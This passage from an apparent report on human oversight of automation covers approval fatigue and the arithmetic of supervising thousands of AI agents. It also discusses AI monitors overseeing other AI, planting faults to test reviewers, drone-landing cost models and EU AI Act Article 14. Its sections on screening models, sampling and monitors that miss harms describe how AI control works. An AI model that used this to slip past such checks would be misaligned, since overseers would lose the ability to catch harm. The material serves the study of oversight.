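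Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations depend on the abilities they think agents erode, and that no interface can cure exhaustion after a long session. The experiments support both sides. Fuller prompts cut the approval of harmful requests from 55 to as little as 24 per cent, a large gain, but the redesigned record for Magentic-UI mostly made people faster and more confident.

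The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can make agents reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this is possible, that different users want conflicting things, and that developers who train agents on people's ratings need those people to pay attention. An agent that usually does what its user wants would also make fewer harmful requests, so each one would be easier to miss.

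Their remedies include many that suit other kinds of supervision, such as breaks, rotation, regular practice without the agent, and committing to an answer before seeing its recommendation. Two apply particularly to agents. The agent can finish a logical unit of work before submitting it, so the operator checks one complete order for insulators instead of 15 separate clicks. And a company can plant known errors in the agent's work to find out whether its reviewers still catch them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge staff.

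### Thousands of agents at once

So far the operator has had one agent. In September 2026, Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at the same time on one of its internal platforms. If each took 200 actions an hour, like the inspection company's agent, together they would take 6 million. The four arrangements differ greatly in how well they work at that volume.

- Approving each action at 8 seconds apiece would keep about 13,000 people busy all the time.
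- A person who watched the agents in turn, for ten seconds each, would need 83 hours to get round them all once. Most would have finished their tasks long before she reached them.
- If a screening model referred 1 action in 200, people would receive 30,000 requests an hour. With a prompt as detailed as Hossain and colleagues', which takes 33 seconds to answer, that is work for about 280 people with no time to spare.
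- Standing rules cost nothing extra per agent, provided that they are "allow" or "never". At this scale, even a few "ask" rules would swamp the staff.

The fan-out formula leads to the same conclusion. A person can supervise many more agents only if each one needs her attention far less often, so software has to make nearly all of the decisions.

People can still check a random sample. If staff examined 3,000 random actions and found none harmful, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of all actions were harmful. This is a useful test of the screening model. But with 6 million actions an hour, there could still be up to about 6,000 harmful ones every hour, enough to do a great deal of damage. Sampling also finds harmful actions only after they have happened.

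Agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistake. A shared mistake is easier to find in a sample because it is common, but thousands of agents may also send requests at the same moment, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their companies, including for safety evaluations. It warns that people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system itself. A person supervising an AI monitor has the same problem as supervisors of earlier automated systems, because the monitor is nearly always right and she has to notice when it misses something. She can test it by planting harmful actions and counting how many it stops, but only for the kinds of harm she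 has thought of.

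## Choosing and combining the designs

The inspection company can choose a design separately for each task, such as landing a failing drone or replanning a route. *Designing automation for human use* (2010) treats the effects on human performance as primary criteria for such choices. The table compares the four designs mostly on those effects. Entries marked E rest mainly on experiments, and those marked I rest mainly on inference.

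| | One-off hand-over | Supervisory control | Adaptive automation | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine workload | Often lower with more automation (E) | Tiring, though there is little to do (E) | Slightly higher if the software gives work back for practice (I) | The whole decision, plus checking the advice (I) |
| Peak workload | High, because a fault interrupts other work (I) | Calls queue up if one person has many machines (E) | Lower (E) | Higher when several alarms sound together (I) |
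| Situation awareness | Usually lower with more automation (E) | Probably falls during a long watch (I) | Somewhat better (E) | Depends on whether the aid shows evidence or only an answer (I) |
| Response to failure | Worse with more automation (E) | People miss many surprises (E) | Better after a spell of manual work (E) | People often follow wrong advice (E) |
| Skill retention | Fades without practice (I) | Fades without practice (I) | No gain in two studies (E) | One study found a loss and another didn't (E) |
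| Staffing | Fewest people (I) | One person for anything from one machine to a dozen or more (E) | Fewer people for the busiest hour (I) | A person for every decision (I) |

An E doesn't mean the matter is settled. Onnasch and colleagues found that performance after failures was worse with more automation, but mostly among students, and nobody can check the average gains that Johnson (2025) reports for adaptive automation. Most of the experiments also compared versions of a single design, so they can show, for example, that more automation lowers awareness within one-off hand-overs, but not that supervisory control gives better awareness than decision support.

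### The expected-cost method

A designer can calculate whether the person or the machine should make a decision that comes up often. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) does this by comparing the expected losses from each one's mistakes. The designer needs to know how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how much is lost with each right or wrong decision, and how often failures occur.

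Suppose the decision is whether to land a drone whose motor may be failing. A hazardous fault occurs in 1 flight in 200, and a missed fault costs 1,000 units. If a crash costs $20,000, as before, one unit is $20. The person lands 70 per cent of faulty drones and 1 per cent of healthy ones. The machine lands 95 per cent of faulty drones and 5 per cent of healthy ones. Landing a healthy drone costs F units, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs per flight are:

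person: 0.005 × 0.30 × 1,000 + 0.995 × 0.01 × F = 1.5 + 0.00995F

machine: 0.005 × 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.995 × 0.05 × F = 0.25 + 0.04975F

The two costs are equal when 1.25 = 0.0398F, which gives F ≈ 31.4. The machine is cheaper when a needless landing costs less than about 31 units ($630), and the person is cheaper above that. Over farmland, where someone only has to collect the drone, a needless landing might cost 5 units, so the machine should decide. It might cost 100 units beside a road, where the police might have to close a lane, so the decision should go to the person.

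The break-even point rises with the fault rate, from about 6 units when 1 flight in 1,000 has a fault to about 128 when 1 in 50 does. A company that overestimates its fault rate will therefore give the machine too many decisions.

The choice also depends on the alarm threshold the engineers set. This machine has the same error rates as the motor monitor from the discussion of decision support. With a stricter threshold, that monitor caught 76 per cent of faults and gave false alarms on only 0.5 per cent of healthy flights. At that setting, the machine would make fewer mistakes of both kinds than the person, and would be cheaper whatever a needless landing costs. Sheridan and Parasuraman note that their method can also compare different modes of automation. The company should make that comparison before concluding that a person is better.

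### When the person and the machine work together

The method's largest omission is that it compares a person alone with a machine alone, when the company would probably use both. The table adds some combinations, assuming that the person and the machine make mistakes independently. In the last row, the drone lands by itself when the evidence is strong, and the person decides when it is weak.

| Who lands the drone | Faulty drones landed | Healthy drones landed | Cost per flight over farmland (F = 5) | Cost per flight beside a road (F = 100) |
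|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70% | 1% | 1.55 | 2.50 |
| Machine alone | 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 5.23 |
| Machine alone, strict threshold | 76% | 0.5% | 1.22 | 1.70 |
| Either one | 98.5% | 6% | 0.37 | 6.00 |
| Only if both agree | 66.5% | 0.05% | 1.68 | 1.72 |
| Machine on strong evidence, person on weak | 89% | 0.5% | 0.56 | 1.08 |

Beside a road, splitting the decisions by strength of evidence has the lowest cost by far. But this optimistically assumes that the person judges doubtful cases as well as she judges flights overall. If she lands only 30 per cent of the faulty drones in the doubtful group, and 10 per cent of the healthy ones, the cost rises to 1.86 and the company would do better to use the strict machine alone.

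*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives an upper limit on what the two can achieve together. It uses d′, the measure of how well someone can tell a fault from normal running:

d′ together ≤ √(d′ person² + d′ machine²)

Here the person's d′ is 2.85 and the machine's is 3.29, so their combined d′ can be at most 4.35. At that level they could land 98 per cent of faulty drones and only 1 per cent of healthy ones. To reach that maximum, the person would have to give the machine's signal exactly the right weight against her own reading of the evidence every time.

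Real people adjust to the machine in less helpful ways. They ignore alerts that are often false, and *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007) reports that they rely less on the machine's silence as its misses become more common. So the operator's 70 per cent depends partly on the machine. It may fall when the company installs one that seldom misses a fault, because she has less reason to look.

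The expected cost is also only an average. A company that one crash would bankrupt might reasonably pay more per flight to make crashes rarer. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value. Goodrich and Boer (2000) argue in *Designing Human-Centered Automation* that the choice between assisting and replacing a person involves several attributes, including the person's own goals and capabilities. Converting them all into one cost can hide a trade-off that somebody ought to decide openly. The method is best for ruling out poor arrangements and finding which numbers the company most needs to measure.

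### Conditions that decide the choice

Sometimes there is too little time to rely on a person. If she has 10 seconds to take over, she would be late about once in twelve attempts, given the distribution of take-over times assumed earlier. If the drone can't stay in the air any longer than that, it has to start landing by itself. Replanning a route in a gust takes minutes, so she has time to choose.

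Where there is time, the company should consider whether the action can be undone. A drone that wrongly flies to a field and waits there can fly back, so the operator can review the decision afterwards, but nobody can recover a photograph that an office agent has permanently deleted. For irreversible actions, a rule that blocks them is safer than one that asks the user each time, since participants in Yan's experiment approved two-thirds of the overreach that their standing rules referred back to them.

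Automation is better suited to failures that engineers can predict. They know what a failing motor looks like and can program a response to it. They are less likely to have prepared for a kite string around a rotor, which a human operator may recognise at once. But the operator can only help if she has been following the flight, so a company that relies on her to handle surprises has to give her a continuing role.

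The choice also depends on whether the machine can detect that it is near its limits. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes two accidents in which the autopilot was near its limits and didn't warn the crew. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost an engine near California and began to roll right. The autopilot countered the roll, and the pilot, who had his hands off the controls, didn't notice how much it was correcting until the aircraft pitched down and a wing dropped. He regained control at 9,500 feet. In 1994 an ATR-72 near Chicago had more ice on its right wing than on its left. The autopilot held the aircraft straight, then reached its limit and disengaged, and the aircraft rolled sharply into a dive from which the crew couldn't recover.

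The drone's autopilot could hide a weak motor in the same way. Somebody has to watch the drone unless the autopilot reports how much power the other motors have left, in which case the operator can do other work and wait for a warning.

When many vehicles need help for the same reason, their requests can overwhelm a staff sized for an average day, as requests from Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco blackout. A gust or a faulty software update could cause the same problem with drones. Each drone therefore needs a safe way to wait, because no affordable number of operators could help them all at once.

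Some combinations of these conditions leave no useful role for a person. If a fault destroys the drone within five seconds and the software can't detect it, neither watching nor advice will help. The company needs a drone with a spare motor, or a route that avoids roads.

### A combined design for the drones

Suppose each operator has six drones, one fewer than the 70 per cent rule allows. The company could divide the work like this:

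| Situation | What the software does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | Flies the drones and monitors the motors | Reads photographs, and monitors the motors herself for ten minutes each shift |
| A drone loses its tower | Hovers and asks for help | Points the camera at the tower |
| Weak evidence of a failing motor | Moves the drone away from the road and shows her the readings | Decides whether to land |
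| Strong evidence of a failing motor | Starts landing at once and tells her | Can choose another landing place |
| A gust | Starts "Shelter" at a wind speed she has set | Decides when each drone resumes |
| Three or more drones waiting | Takes over route planning | Takes it back when she has caught up |

Automatic landing is handed over to the drone once, because people are too slow to do it. When a motor's condition is in doubt, decision support shows the operator readings instead of a recommendation, since wrong recommendations tend to do more harm than wrong information. Moving the drone away from the road first gives the operator time and is easy to reverse. Over farmland, where a needless landing does little harm, the drone can land even on weak evidence.

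Before a system flies, engineers should trace how one part's failure could affect the rest. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) does this for software that recommends a landing sequence to a person. The analysts started from the moment the person sees the recommendation, traced the effects forward to her choice between accepting it and using her own judgement, and then worked backward to two possible causes. The software might receive data at the edge of the conditions it was built for, or its sequence might keep changing after small changes in the data.

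The drone has a similar weakness. In turbulence, the evidence for a motor fault could switch between weak and strong every few seconds, so the drone would start landing, stop and start again while the operator tried to keep track. A simple remedy is to let only the operator cancel an emergency landing once it has begun.

### Testing with rare failures

The operator's judgement of doubtful motors is the part of the design that most needs testing. With 60 flights a day, she would get about three of these cautions daily, but only about one every 18 working days would come from a real fault. Testing her on real faults alone would take years, so the company has to insert simulated ones.

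The cost calculation gives a pass mark. Beside a road, her decisions lower the total cost only if she lands at least 4.7 times as large a share of the faulty drones as of the healthy ones. If she lands 5 per cent of healthy drones after a caution, for instance, she has to land at least 24 per cent of faulty ones. A test could run as follows:

1. On 1 flight in 1,000, the software shows an operator the readings of a motor that is starting to fail. This roughly doubles the natural rate of such faults, so they stay rare.
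2. If she orders a landing, the software records her decision and tells her that the fault was simulated before the drone descends.
3. Real cautions that turn out to be harmless show how often she lands healthy drones.
4. In a simulator, she also practises complete landings, and meets faults that the software misses and gusts that hit all six drones.

Ten operators would see about 20 inserted faults in seven weeks. If they caught 14, that would be enough to pass, and the true rate would probably lie between 48 and 86 per cent. To detect a rise from 70 to 85 per cent between two screen designs, the company would need about 120 inserted faults for each. Collecting both sets would take more than a year and a half of flying at this rate, so the company should compare the designs in the simulator. Operators will expect more faults there than in flight, but this will be true for both screens.

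The inserted faults should include gradual ones. In a 1976 analysis described by MITRE, an American research organisation, Curry and Gai thought that operators with poor information have particular trouble with failures that develop continuously. A company that inserted only sudden faults might therefore overestimate how well its operators detect failures.

Curry and Gai also divide the response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. By scoring each step separately, the company could see what to fix. An operator who notices a problem but mistakenly attributes it to the wind needs different training from one who never looks at the display.

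### What Article 14 requires

In the European Union, some of this will become a legal duty under the AI Act, which regulates systems it classes as high-risk, including many in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The safeguards must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it to take.

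As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

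The last item on the list is demanding for a drone, which has no safe way to halt above a road. The duty to support awareness of automation bias is much weaker, and the Pakistani trial suggests that training alone doesn't remove the bias. The article also sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch mistakes, so a company could supply good instructions and a working stop button without learning whether its overseers notice a fault.

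These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. The regulation didn't change the wording of Article 14. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the start to depend on the standards being ready, but the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates.

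Systems already on the market before those dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas explains that a company can keep selling new units of the same model as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. So an employer could still be using a hiring system in 2032 that never had to meet Article 14.

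Machinery and aviation are covered through their own laws. The Commission has to write requirements equivalent to the AI Act's into machinery law by 2 August 2028, and must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components. The inspection drone's flight software would probably come under aviation rules, so its operators may never deal with Article 14 of the Act directly.

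### Whether a nominal overseer is a safeguard

A company can appear to provide human oversight by seating somebody at a screen. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports the complaint that too many people stop worrying about an AI once someone is looking it over. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a more serious criticism from Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that oversight policies assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argued that these policies therefore allow government agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and avoid blame for the harm.

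Sometimes an overseer has nothing to add even when she pays attention. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a control room where an alert means that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Sending someone to inspect an empty container costs 750 shekels, and cleaning one that still holds milk costs 5,040. But when the operator also thinks the container is empty, the chance that it holds milk is only 0.00003, so trusting the alert costs a fraction of a shekel on average. The alert is so reliable that she should comply even if she suspects it is false. The study measures her responsibility by how far her actions depend on anything besides the machine's signal. Here that measure is zero, though her employer could still blame her for spoiled milk.

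In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) attribute much of the confusion to people using one word for two activities. *Control* takes place before or during operation and aims to prevent failures, as when an operator lands a failing drone. *Oversight* mostly reviews what has happened, or sets policy, and aims to detect failures, repair the damage and give people reasons to avoid the next one, as when a manager reviews the cracks missed last month. Preventing harm through oversight also requires some form of control. A person who only approves what the software has already decided gives the process a "veneer" of oversight.

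The distinction between control and oversight is useful because either can fail while the other works. A monthly review can't save a drone that is falling now, and an operator who saves it may never learn that the same motor has failed on four other drones. But the distinction doesn't match the law, because the stop button counts as human oversight under Article 14 and Manheim and Homewood would call it control. They also accept that some arrangements fit either label, such as a quality inspector at the end of a production line. The company could follow their main advice without using the labels, by documenting what each person is supposed to prevent or detect, and how.

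Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by its results. On their definition, it is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three ways to achieve this, each more demanding than the one before:

- taking over when the machine fails or reaches its limits
- noticing its errors and deciding whether to override it
- relying on it so selectively that the person and the machine do better together than either does alone

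They also recommend at least three layers of oversight. Somebody corrects individual outputs in real time, somebody else looks for patterns across many tasks and has the system redesigned or retrained, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. They warn that a badly designed arrangement creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to prevent it.

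Oversight should be judged by its results, but these are hard to measure because nobody can observe how much harm would have occurred without the overseer. Deliberately inserting failures gives an estimate, but only for errors that somebody has thought to insert. Having three layers of oversight also helps with the illusion of control, since an operator who can't correct a recurrent fault can pass it to someone who can. Each layer needs its own information, though, because layers that all read the same summary from the same software will miss the same errors.

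Wilson and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop". In a control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends commands back to the machine. An operator steering a drone is part of such a loop, but a system that decides on benefit claims doesn't normally send its decisions back to the many sources of information behind them. Being "in the loop" can also just mean being kept informed, so the phrase can suggest that a person has control when they only receive a copy of the result.

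Wilson and colleagues also point to a legal incentive to use the phrase "human in the loop". Some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation that adds a person to the process may remove those rights, however little the person does. This argument is stronger than the one about metaphor, because they don't measure whether the phrase misleads anyone, and some decisions do feed back, slowly, when a claimant appeals. They propose surveys and workplace studies to find out what people "in the loop" do. They also give sound practical advice, which is to ask anyone who claims that a system has a human in the loop what effect that person has and what the evidence is.

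Even a weak overseer can make a system safer. If a machine misses 5 per cent of faults and the overseer catches only a tenth of those, 4.5 per cent go undetected. But if having an overseer persuades the company to buy a cheaper machine that misses 6 per cent, 5.4 per cent go undetected, which is worse than using the better machine with no overseer. Before counting the overseer as a safeguard, the company should know how many deliberately planted faults the overseer catches, and whether it would have accepted the same machine without one.
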